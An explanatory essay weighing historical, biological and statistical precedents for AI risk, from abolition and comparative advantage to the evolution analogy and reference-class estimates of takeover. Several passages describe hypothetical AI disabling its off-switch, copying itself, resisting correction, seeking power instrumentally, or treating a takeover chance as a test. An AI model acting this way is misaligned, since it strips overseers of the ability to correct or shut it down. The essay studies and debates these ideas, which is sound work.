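Stronger groups have sometimes protected weaker ones at considerable expense to themselves. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and for decades afterwards its navy hunted other countries' slave ships. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the whole campaign cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. In 1833 Parliament voted to free most of the enslaved people in the empire. It set aside £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, to compensate the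 slave owners, and gave nothing to the people they had enslaved.

Some historians give conscience less credit for abolition. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery once it had become less profitable, but Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the slave colonies were still thriving when the campaign began. Enslaved people also made slavery harder to maintain. They won a war of independence in Haiti, and a large revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831 helped persuade Parliament to abolish slavery. To the extent that revolts contributed to abolition, it shows what a weaker group can gain by fighting back, which would reassure us about AI only if we could still do so.

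Animals are a clearer test because they can't rebel or argue their case. Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and in 1982 most whaling nations agreed to stop commercial whaling. These were real concessions, but by 1982 few people needed whale oil because cheaper substitutes had replaced it. The number of animals on farms has also grown enormously in the two centuries since the 1822 law. People seem most willing to protect animals when they have to give up little to do it.

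Protecting humanity would also take little effort for a very powerful AI, so even a small amount of concern for people might be enough. But something would have to produce that concern. Abolitionists relied on their audience's ability to see an enslaved person as someone like themselves, and on a religion that both sides claimed to follow. AI systems learn from writing that includes the arguments of both abolitionists and slave owners, so they can repeat either. Repeating the abolitionists' arguments wouldn't show that an AI cares about people, because knowing what people find morally persuasive is useful both to an agent that wants to do right and to one that wants to manipulate them.

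Moral reform usually came generations after the stronger side had taken control, too late to help most of the people that side had harmed.

Trade offers the weaker party protection that does not depend on anyone's conscience. The economist David Ricardo showed in 1817 that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 10 buildings, while a person can write 1 report or inspect 1 building. For each building it inspects, the AI gives up 10 reports it could have written, while the person gives up only 1. If the person inspects a building in exchange for 5 reports, the AI saves 5 reports and the person gains 4.

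Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that a stronger and a weaker party can both gain from trade, but it doesn't show that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed and stabling. People could face the same problem if machines did their work for less than the price of food and land.

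The stronger party must also prefer trading to taking. Luxembourg prospers beside neighbours that could occupy it in a day, because they would lose far more in a war than they could seize, and treaties and allies would add to those losses. Germany did occupy it in both world wars. The Spaniards' Indigenous allies also had treaties, and some of them were better off for a time, but they lost most of their bargaining power once Cortés no longer needed their soldiers. Humanity's position would depend on whether people could still impose heavy losses on an AI that stole from them, through courts, physical control of power and chips, or other AI systems that sided with them.

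### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

So far, all the stronger parties have been human, and some scientists think this ruins the argument. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, whatever the goal is, so being smart is different from wanting something. He says humans are both intelligent and competitive because natural selection, a competitive process, produced them. He writes that intelligence itself doesn't require an agent to become a conquistador, and he offers women as an example of advanced intelligence without that defect.

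Computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a similar case in a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals whose rank affected how many offspring they left, and that AI systems, which have no such ancestry, would have the drive only if someone built it in. LeCun likes to mention orangutans, which are very intelligent but mostly live alone and show little interest in ruling one another.

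They are right that people project human ambitions onto machines, and the objection is a good answer to anyone who infers an AI's motives from those of Cortés. The example of women is weaker. The economists Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish found that European states ruled by queens between 1480 and 1913 were more often at war than those ruled by kings. Other rulers attacked some of these queens, but the married queens were also more likely to attack. A ruler's situation evidently matters as well as her temperament. But queens are human, so the finding does not show what an AI would do in their place.

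The objection also leaves out most of the harm humans have done to animals. The settlers who hunted New Zealand's moa to extinction had no wish to dominate them. An AI could have none of an alpha male's psychology and still take land, energy or computing power that people needed.

The usual reply to Pinker and LeCun is instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent may seek power because it is useful for other goals, even if it doesn't value power itself. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in the following years. Hinton's two subgoals are a strong version of it, since Fortune quotes him as expecting "any kind of agentic AI" to try to stay alive.

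Russell and LeCun debated the idea on Facebook in 2019, using Russell's example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot scores 1 if it delivers the coffee and 0 if it doesn't, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling the switch would raise its expected score from 0.9 to 1, so a robot that maximises its expected score will do so if it can. It would do this because it can't fetch coffee while it is off, even if it has no fear of death.

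LeCun replied that the robot's interest in surviving would end when it delivered the coffee, and that developers would have to be remarkably stupid to give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. Developers could, for instance, subtract 0.2 from the robot's score whenever it touched the switch. Disabling the switch would then score only 0.8, so the robot would leave it alone. But it could gain the same 0.1 by locking the door, distracting the person or starting a second copy of itself, and the developers would have to anticipate each of these. Russell and LeCun therefore disagree mostly about how hard it is to engineer safeguards that a very capable system would not find a way around, and the history of conquest provides no evidence on that question.

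Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In a simplified version of their reasoning, an agent can let someone shut it down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, there is a 3 in 4 chance that its favourite is one it can reach only by staying on. If staying on offered 999 outcomes instead of three, the chance would be 99.9%. Having more options is useful for most goals in the sense that most random rankings favour it.

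But developers don't pick goals at random. They try to train systems that accept being shut down, and we can't tell from the theorem how often they will succeed. The theorem also describes agents that choose the best possible action for their goal, while a trained system may have learned habits that don't add up to a consistent goal. Turner himself has since warned against using the result to predict how systems trained with today's methods will behave.

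Human history can't settle whether instrumental convergence is true, though it seems at first to support the claim, since people with very different aims have wanted money and influence. Cortés wanted gold and glory, the abolitionists wanted to end slavery, and both sought powerful allies. The Cistercians, medieval monks who set out to live in poverty and isolation, became some of the largest landowners in Europe.

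All these people, however, belonged to a species that already likes wealth and status. The abbots may have bought land because it served the monastery's religious purpose or because they enjoyed being important, and the purchases would look the same either way. Human history would test the claim only if we could separate the two motives. It might help to compare people who like power equally but whose goals require different amounts of it. A hermit and a missionary may be equally humble, for example, but the missionary has more use for ships and royal favour. Missionaries did generally seek both, which fits the claim, although people who wanted influence may also have been more likely to become missionaries.

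Other species can't show how an agent that didn't evolve would behave, because natural selection shaped them too. This is true even of trees, which compete for light without wanting anything. Human history can therefore illustrate instrumental convergence, but it is a weak test of it. A proper test would need agents that did not evolve, and AI systems are the only ones available.

### The mother and her baby

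Hinton accepts that AI will be more capable than humans and will seek control, but he bases his hope on one precedent. In a speech in Las Vegas on 12 August 2025, he called "a mother being controlled by her baby" the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* gives the full sentence, as quoted by CNN.

Other reports changed the claim slightly. A second Fortune article (2025) describes it as the only example he could cite, which is more modest because there might be others he hadn't thought of. A columnist for SaskToday wrote that the mother is "willingly" controlled. That word isn't in the sentence CNN quoted, but it makes the claim easier to defend.

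Less capable organisms sometimes control more capable ones. One kind of fungus, which has no brain, infects ants and makes them climb a plant and bite into a leaf, where they die and the fungus releases its spores. A cuckoo chick gets a pair of reed warblers to feed it until it is several times their size. These cases offer humanity little hope, because it is hard to see how people would infect or fool an AI that understood them better than they understood it.

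More capable parties also sometimes serve less capable ones willingly. Clever ministers have served dull kings, engineers work for less able shareholders, adult children follow the wishes of a parent with dementia, and cat owners get up early to feed an animal that could not force them to. The king and the shareholders are only slightly less intelligent than those who serve them, and they have law or force on their side. The parent and the cat rely on affection, as the baby does. Hinton's example is therefore one of a few similar cases, and he is roughly right if he means that when the gap is very large, willing service usually depends on the stronger party caring about the weaker one.

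"Controlled" is still too strong a word, because a baby can make its mother feed it but can't choose where the family lives or refuse a vaccination. It can influence her only because she already wants it to thrive. As the child grows, it becomes clearer who is in charge. Hinton also compared AI's power over people to that of an adult who gets a three-year-old to behave by offering sweets (TechCentral.ie, 2026). The same parent-child relationship can therefore illustrate both his hope and his warning.

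A mother's care and a child's attachment to its parents are both partly products of evolution, and AI has no such inheritance. Even with that inheritance, a mother's commitment depends heavily on her circumstances, as the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy has documented. In parts of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, poor parents left huge numbers of newborns at foundling homes, where many soon died.

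Since Hinton wants developers to build this care in, the mother and baby are a design goal and provide no evidence about how AI will behave if developers fail. According to SaskToday, he expects that most caring AI mothers would choose to keep the instinct, since they would not want people to come to harm. Instrumental convergence would help people in this case, because an agent that cares about something has a reason to avoid becoming one that doesn't. But a system with a flawed version of the instinct, such as one that had learned to keep people safe by confining them, would have the same reason to resist correction.

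Several people objected to the proposal, on different grounds. The article in TechCentral.ie calls the metaphor sexist, while accepting that Hinton may not have meant it that way. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, told CNN that it was the wrong way to frame the issue and that she wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and agency. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'* quotes Hinton's call for "AI mothers rather than AI assistants", and he has explained elsewhere that you can fire an assistant but not your mother. This fits Li's worry, because he is asking people to give up the power to dismiss AI in return for its affection.

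LeCun was more sympathetic to Hinton's plan, which he described as a simplified version of what he had recommended for years. His recommendation was to build AI systems that could act only to complete the tasks people gave them, within fixed guardrails. He named submission to humans and empathy as the two most important guardrails. These can conflict, since a good mother empathizes with her baby but doesn't obey it when she thinks that would hurt it.

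## Humans as the product of evolution

Hinton's and LeCun's plans both depend on developers being able to give an AI the character they choose, whether that is motherly care or submission. According to the argument from evolution, training may fail to do this:

1. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave more descendants.
2. Humans came to want other things, including sweet food without calories and sex with contraception.
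3. AI training also favours whatever produces good results.
4. So a trained AI may come to want things that its developers did not intend.

Biologists measure reproductive success as inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives reproduce. Genes that helped their carriers reproduce became more common, but evolution doesn't want fitness or anything else. *Biomimetic alignment* acknowledges that DNA doesn't really want anything, but points out that biologists have learned a great deal about animals by pretending that it does.

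Yudkowsky has made the argument since at least 2007, when he imagined people whose only motive was reproductive fitness in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until too ill to be useful, then kill themselves. He asked why humans have any other motives, since we can work out which acts lead to more descendants. Part of the answer is that nobody had the idea of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Our ancestors had separate appetites for food, sex and company, and in the conditions they lived in, following those appetites usually led to children.

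The current version is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published with Nate Soares in September 2025. Yudkowsky is co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares is its president (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who criticize the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, say that it comes closer than anything else to a canonical argument for AI doom.

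The book's main example is sweetness. Our ancestors needed energy, and a taste for sweet things helped them find it. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but supplies no energy. Someone who knew only that humans had evolved to seek energy would hardly have predicted this. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* retells the example but says the comparison with evolution "may obfuscate more than it reveals". In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the book's general claim: knowing that a mind evolved, or learned from data, tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances.

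The book goes much further, concluding in a passage quoted by *IABIED Book Review* that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Readers disagree about how much of this rests on evolution. One defender reads the analogy as showing only that the link between training and wants is complicated. In this view, the book argues separately that some complications would be hard to notice or fix, and that others would appear only after an AI had reflected on its aims or built further AIs. Other readers doubt that many people would understand the chapter this way. Unintended wants also don't by themselves imply extinction. Transformer's *Book Review* objects that the book never convincingly explains why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might suit us better.

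### Have people failed at reproducing?

There are more than eight billion people, while the other great apes together number well under a million. If evolution had a goal, humans would look like one of its great successes. Some critics therefore reject premise 2 and say that human brains are very good at spreading human genes.

*A lot of people want kids*, a page in the book's online supplement, responds to them with a thought experiment in which parents could give their children a safe, beneficial treatment that replaced the children's DNA. The supplement predicts that most parents would eventually be delighted to accept, which would show that they care about children and not about genes.

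*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an essay that readers were debating in 2026, objects that this argument confuses genes as stretches of DNA with genes as units of inheritance. Natural selection acts on the units of inheritance. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would gain nothing, because it would have no more offspring. On this view, parents who want a child to take after them already want what selection favours, whatever molecule carries the traits.

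The objection works against the thought experiment, but sperm donation is a better test. A donor can have dozens of children who inherit his traits in the ordinary way, and other people will pay to raise them. If men wanted descendants above all, clinics would have long queues of volunteers, but many clinics have to pay donors.

The figure of eight billion is also a poor measure of fitness. Selection works on differences within a population, so a gene spreads when its carriers leave more descendants than their neighbours. If every family doubled in size, no gene's share of the population would change. The population grew so quickly mainly because fewer children died, which is what their parents wanted. Meanwhile, the average number of births per woman fell from about five in the early 1960s to a little over two today. South Korea's rate was about 0.7 in 2023, which would make each generation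 roughly a third the size of the one before.

One commenter on the essay judged that people are doing "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum", which seems right. The essay replies that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer people alive in 2026, because our ancestors would have had less time for the work that kept their children alive. But this is very hard to check, and it can't explain why people in rich countries, who could easily feed five children, usually stop at one or two.

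Whether to call this success or failure matters less than what it would mean for an AI to be like us. In an earlier essay, *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares separated two claims. The first, which he hoped everyone would accept, is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. The second, more controversial claim is that if an AI's aims included goodness only in the way that ours include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. The size of the human population does not refute the second claim. Humans may have spread their genes very widely and still be a bad model for a servant, because we drop the behaviour that evolution favoured whenever we find a more enjoyable substitute.

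But the same record is also evidence against the most pessimistic reading. Most parents love their children and will make great sacrifices for them, so at least some of what people want is still connected to reproduction.

### What genes can put into a brain

The best-known critic of the analogy is Quintin Pope, who was a doctoral student at Oregon State University when Filan (2023) interviewed him. He mainly objects to premise 3. Evolution changed genomes, which contain instructions for building a brain that can learn, along with some crude inborn rewards, such as pleasure at the taste of sugar. A person's wants are not in the genome and develop over years of learning. AI developers, by contrast, directly adjust the weights, which hold what the system has learned. Pope argues along similar lines in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

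Alexander Turner, who proved the theorem about power-seeking, has developed this point. Each brain forms its idea of a grandchild from its own experience, in its own pattern of connections, so a gene has no fixed place to attach a reward to that idea. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* concludes that evolution could never have produced adults who reliably wanted something as abstract as fitness, and that its failure to do this is therefore hardly any evidence about AI. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because people would lack the desire for fitness whether AI training usually works or usually fails.

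Defenders reply that evolution also failed to instill easier goals. Hunter-gatherers had no concept of genetic fitness, but they knew what a grandchild was. Wanting as many grandchildren as possible would have been a good substitute for wanting genetic fitness, yet few people want that above everything else. Turner would answer that genes could not link a desire to the idea of a grandchild either. But genes do lead most parents to love their baby, presumably through simpler signals such as its face and its cry. Genes apparently can influence what people want, though not very precisely.

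Training gives developers a much more precise tool, but it may not be precise enough. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* observes that language models can explain inclusive genetic fitness, or what people want from a companion animal, better than most people can, so training could connect such a concept to a model's behavior. The essay concedes that a model may understand its developers' intentions without adopting them. Evolutionary biologists, for example, know exactly what fitness is and still use contraception.

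Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, also disputes a second use of the analogy, which concerns capability. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and some people expect AI to make a similar leap, the "sharp left turn", that would make every safety method ineffective.

Pope uses rough arithmetic to explain the human leap in ability. If a brain makes two small changes to itself every second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while evolution adjusts the genome once. For most of the history of life, nearly all of that learning died with the learner, until human culture began to preserve some of it. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Other animals also pass on some of what they learn, so the contrast is less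 sharp than he suggests. AI developers don't throw away a billion steps of learning for every step they keep, so Pope sees no similar mass of lost learning that an AI could start to preserve. He does think AI could improve quickly by doing AI research, but through a different process from the one that transformed humans.

He also argues that if we understand why something happened to humans, and the cause is absent from AI, we should stop mentioning evolution. He compares evolution to a carmaker run by insane space clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers have nothing to learn from this.

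The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out almost every reference class anyone uses. He added that the comparison would work only if the clowns were also building the best cars in the world. A reply to the *Response* argued that two cases can look alike but have entirely different causes, and that one is then no evidence about the other.

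Pope's rule is sound, and it is close to the second of the three questions for any precedent, whether the cause is present in AI. But we can apply it only when we know the whole cause. Although his account of culture explains the leap in human abilities quite well, it doesn't explain why people want sucralose.

### Learning within a lifetime

Pope and Turner prefer to compare AI training to how one person learns. Brains and neural networks both start with connections that encode very little knowledge, and both improve by predicting what comes next and by strengthening whatever led to a reward. The table shows which parts correspond in each comparison.

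| Human case | If evolution is like training | If evolution is like research |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The training run | Researchers trying out designs |
| The genome | The weights | The training program and its rewards |
| Learning within a lifetime | What a system picks up while working on a task | The training run |

The choice affects what we can conclude from contraception. In the book's version, evolution trained humans on the savannah, and we misbehaved when our surroundings changed. Pope objects that nobody alive today grew up on the savannah. A modern child who likes ice cream learned to like it by eating it. In his terms, ancient and modern people are separate training runs, so the difference between them doesn't show one trained system changing its behaviour in a new setting.

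Pope is right about individual people, but the genome did go through such a change of setting. Selection shaped our inborn liking for sugar when sugar was scarce, and we have almost the same genes now that it is plentiful. AI systems also fit the middle column a little better than they did when Pope wrote in 2023, because an agent that works for hours and keeps notes can learn things during a task that developers never put into its weights.

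Learning within a lifetime is also useful evidence because, as Turner and Pope pointed out in 2022, there are billions of people to study, whereas humans evolved only once. We can ask how often learners end up with the values their teachers hoped for, and the answers are mixed. Most children come to care about other people, though usually about a few of them far more than the rest. They adopt their parents' particular beliefs less reliably. About a third of American adults, for example, no longer identify with the religion they grew up in.

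People don't always pursue what rewards their brains. Most people who have heard that heroin is pleasant don't want to try it. Turner argues that an AI, too, need not want the reward used to train it. It might instead learn to care about things that came with reward, which could include honesty and helpfulness, but also flattery if the people who judged its answers liked it.

The rival comparison supports the modest conclusion of the argument from evolution, that a learner may end up wanting something other than what the process rewarded. But it gives more reason to hope that the difference will be small. Pope's approach, known as shard theory, describes a mind as a collection of desires that different situations bring out, rather than as the pursuit of a single goal. Such a mind could have some unwanted desires without sacrificing everything else to them.

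The billions of human cases are less informative than such a large sample would usually be, because all of them share one species' inborn rewards. We can learn from them how much people vary, but not what would happen under rewards no human has ever had. Most people also never gain enough power to reveal what they would do with it.

### Trainers who can watch and choose

The philosopher William MacAskill sees a basic difference between evolution and AI development. Evolution had no foresight or goal, and no way to intervene when a person started to want things that did not serve reproductive fitness. Developers will be trying to produce AI that behaves well even in unfamiliar situations. They can test a system in situations designed to bring out its worst behaviour, examine its workings to some extent, and train away any tendency to seek power, which evolution often rewarded.

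A character in *The Standard Analogy*, a written dialogue, objects to the idea that training for something doesn't get you that thing. She says experience contradicts it, because people train neural networks for very specific tasks all the time.

For these reasons, some critics would use animal breeding as the analogy instead of evolution. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, thinks that people bred for friendliness and obedience would probably stay friendly and obedient across the range of situations humans now face. He expects this might break down at abilities far beyond ours. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* points out that developers, like breeders, decide what to reward. Nobody chooses what a child's brain rewards, and it may make bullying feel good. Even so, the essay warns that an extremely intelligent dog might love its owners and still replace them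 after deciding that better owners were possible.

Defenders of the book answer that selection controls only what the selector can see. Tigers can ambush deer despite being bright orange because deer have trouble telling orange from green. Selection favoured tigers that deer failed to notice, so any colour that fooled deer would have worked. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got a result they neither expected nor wanted, dogs that struggle to breathe.

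Kaj Sotala draws a more hopeful lesson from biology in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. He argues that evolution selected for particular traits in particular places, such as digesting milk among herders, rather than for fitness itself, which measures how strong that selection was. On this account, evolved creatures mostly keep doing the specific things that selection favoured. If developers always select for the same behaviour, an AI should be even more likely to keep it up.

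One reader of *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* accepted most of the biology but still found natural selection a reasonable analogy. Another comment on the paper explained why it might be. Any test also selects for everything else that would pass it equally well. When humans were evolving, an appetite for sex and a desire for descendants led to much the same behaviour, so selection could not favour one over the other based on results. The appetite was also safer, because a brain that tried to calculate its fitness would have made harmful mistakes.

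This doesn't settle which of the equally successful dispositions a learner will acquire. Turner warns against predicting that by counting the possibilities. He cites a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, about one in every 100,000 possible problems. The number of rules that fit those examples but fail elsewhere is too large to write out, yet the network learned one that also worked on new problems. Neural networks tend to find simple rules, and the intended rule is often simple. But an unintended rule can be simple too, like "go to the right-hand end", the rule learned by the agent that ran past its coin.

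### Which version survives

Humans probably came to want things other than fitness for three reasons. Selection couldn't favour one motive over another when both led to the same behaviour. Genes could shape motives only roughly. Our surroundings then changed faster than selection could adapt us to them.

Different motives can produce the same behavior, which is a problem for AI training as it was for evolution, since developers also judge a system largely by what it does. Genes are a rough tool for shaping motives, but AI training mostly avoids this problem because developers can adjust a system's weights directly and far more often. Advanced AI would likely face a sudden change of surroundings when it moved from supervised tests to having real power. Developers can rehearse some of that change, but a system may recognize an apparent chance to take over the world as a test.

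Developers might prevent the outcome through inspection and retraining, which have no equivalent in evolution, but these methods work best on faults that show up early. If an unwanted motive produced good behaviour until the system became powerful, developers might see nothing to correct.

Human evolution therefore still shows that selecting for a result doesn't guarantee a desire for it, and even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* grants this. The case also shows that such a mismatch can stay hidden, because people's appetites served their fitness fairly well for tens of thousands of years before anyone made a contraceptive pill.

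Human evolution does not show that advanced AI would probably want something other than what it was trained for. Counting more species wouldn't strengthen the case, because no other animal could have wanted fitness, and counting individual people only repeats the human case. At least one likely cause of the mismatch between fitness and what humans want is largely absent from AI, and nobody knows how much of the mismatch it explains. Evolution also provides no evidence about how well inspection and retraining will work, because it involved neither.

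MacAskill agrees that training can give an AI goals its developers didn't intend. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he puts the existential risk from AI between 1% and 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think building superintelligence with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. The history of our species is compatible with both estimates.

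## Choosing a reference class for AI

A larger set of past cases might separate a 1% risk from near-certain extinction better than one species can. Suckling and Sforza got a useful rate for weed control by counting 512 organisms, but they knew which organisms to count. Anyone looking for a base rate for advanced AI first has to decide what kind of thing it is, and that decision can change the answer more than a thousandfold.

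### One case, many classes

An insurer estimates a customer's chance of dying within a year from the share of similar customers who died in a year. If the customer smokes and runs marathons, she belongs to two groups with different death rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It arises whenever a case belongs to two classes with different rates of the outcome and neither class contains the other. Both rates can be accurate, and comparing them gives no reason to prefer either.

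*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) uses an old puzzle about a rodeo. A thousand people attend, but only ten paid. Ten of the thousand are former Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three are Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with the whole crowd, 33% with the Canadians and 10% with the scouts.

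The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable data. His rule excludes the whole crowd but doesn't determine whether to use the scouts or the Canadians. The class of Canadian scouts is narrower than either, but it contains only Alfred, so it provides no other cases to learn from.

The headcounts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian. That can only be Alfred. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would be back. The percentages could not have settled the question without this fact about how the groups overlap.

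In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects all the main theories of probability, not just those that define it as a frequency, and that the versions which escape it give no guidance about what to believe. He proposes that conditional probability is the basic kind. Alfred has one chance of having sneaked in given that he is a Canadian and another given that he is a scout, and he need not have a single correct chance apart from such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which number is the real one, but a guard deciding whether to throw Alfred out still needs to know which number to act on.

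Advanced AI would be a technology, a made agent, a commercial product and an alleged threat to human survival, and some people would say it resembles a new species. Its narrowest class is advanced AI, which has no members yet.

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions instead of one. Suppose a hospital has two statistical models that predict which patients will need to come back. For the same 1,000 patients, one model predicts that about 30% will return and the other predicts 10%. The hospital can wait and count how many do. If 280 patients return, the second model was wrong about that group, and the hospital can correct it. It can then repeat the process with another group on which the models disagree. Each correction reduces a model's error, which can't fall below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that rarely disagree by much. Roth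 and Tolbert calculate that about 34,000 records could bring two fairly good models within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients.

This procedure can't settle a dispute about the first AI to surpass people, because there will be at most one such event. One expert's estimate of a 1% chance of disaster and another's of 90% may both be consistent with everything that has happened so far. Smaller questions, such as how often today's AI agents ignore an instruction, have thousands of outcomes.

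### Six classes and their answers

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to work out what various reference classes imply about AI more capable than people. He thought nobody had done this before, and he called it a rough, non-academic exercise that required many subjective decisions. He looked at two outcomes over fifty years, human extinction and AI controlling resources that people would otherwise have.

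The table gives his range for each class, with two kinds of weighted average. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, which a few high estimates can pull up. His geometric mean averages the odds by multiplying them, so very low estimates count for more.

| Reference class | What he estimated | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species made extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
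| Newly dominant species | Share of resources taken | Near 0–50% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 4.7–50% | 20% | 29% |
| Past technologies | Chance of human extinction | 0.61–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Past technologies | Chance of transforming society | 1.3–18% | 14% | 9.2% |
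| AI to date | Chance of killing everyone | 0–0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| AI to date | Share of the economy automated | 34–69% | 31% | 56% |
| Product defects | Share of products with a serious defect | Near 0–59% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

Even with species as the reference class, the rate depends heavily on which species count as relevant. Freitas-Groff starts from an estimate that half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If humans are the only relevant species, the rate is 50%. But other great apes are intelligent too, and as far as he knows none of them has caused an extinction. Dividing the same estimate by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1%.

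His figures for past technologies have a similar weakness. No invention has caused human extinction, so a simple count gives an absurdly overconfident estimate of zero risk. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a standard statistical formula, in which the estimated risk from the next threatening invention is 1 ÷ (2 + 2*n*) after *n* such inventions have caused no extinctions. The formula gives 50% when there are no past inventions, and the estimate falls with each one that proves harmless. Grouping inventions into broad categories gave him 5%, which corresponds to nine categories, and counting them singly gave him 0.6%, which corresponds to 81 inventions. Both calculations cover the same history, but dividing it more finely made the estimated risk about eight times lower. He thinks the method overestimates the risk because it leaves out everything else we know, including how long humans have survived.

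The known threats include asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, and he expects their rates to underestimate the risk from AI. Killing every last person by accident is hard, but an agent pursuing a goal could look for the survivors.

He puts little trust in two of the reference classes, AI to date and product defects. AI systems had killed so few people by 2023 that none of the curves he fitted to the deaths passed a statistical test. Two of his averages for that class also fall outside the ranges they are meant to summarise. A car recall is a poor guide to what would count as a defect in an AI, or to how much harm the defect would do.

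Depending on how he interpreted and combined the classes, his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimate of the share of human resources that AI would control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of roughly 16% to 26%. The gap between the two outcomes surprised him. He explains it partly by noting that governments and companies have captured a great deal of the world's wealth, and that several inventions have transformed society but none has ended it.

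The higher figures don't necessarily mean that people lose control of AI. An automated factory adds to AI's share of economic activity even if its owners still control it. Freitas-Groff also notes that what he calls takeover could leave people better off.

His most useful finding is that the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. The loss of large animals was the only case that by itself gave a chance of extinction well above 50%. Someone who expects disaster therefore has to give that case a special status or argue from something other than reference classes, while someone who thinks the risk is negligible has to explain why humanity's treatment of other species deserves almost no weight.

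By his figures, 62% to 80% of very large animals disappeared from the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their relatives for much longer. If that longer coexistence explains the difference, a gradual increase in AI's abilities would be safer than a sudden one. But people would have to use the extra time to learn, whereas the animals could evolve new instincts.

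### A technology or an agent?

The species class gives high estimates of risk because humans choose what to do and can want land that another animal is using. The technology class gives lower estimates because its inventions mostly did what people used them for. Much of the dispute about AI is therefore over whether it is more like past machines or past agents.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-developed case for using machines as the reference class in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is a separate species whose arrival people can only await.

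They begin with how slowly new technology spreads. A new method has to become a product, and then organisations have to change how they work before they get much out of it. Factories took about four decades to benefit fully from electric power, because owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and only later rebuilt their factories around many small ones. Uses where mistakes can cause serious harm spread even more slowly. A widely sold system for predicting sepsis missed about two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital, and failures like this make hospitals more careful about the next system.

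Their second argument is that intelligence is different from power. Modern people have roughly the same brains as their ancestors of 50,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better technology. AI is part of that technology, so people who use it will become more capable along with it. Safety depends on how much power an AI system has, and people decide that when they give it permissions, money and access to other machines.

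They therefore see control as a familiar engineering problem. Operators of power stations and aircraft use monitoring, limited permissions, independent checks and automatic shutdowns so that they don't depend on any one part working properly. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep control. Cruise, a driverless taxi company, lost its permit after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, and its owner later stopped funding the taxi business.

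Narayanan and Kapoor use the same reasoning against the well-known story of an AI that destroys the world because someone told it to make paperclips. An AI could do this only if people had given it enormous power, and they would first have tried it on smaller jobs, where a system that took instructions so literally would have failed. In later essays, they also point to the many stages at which people can intervene before an invention has its effects.

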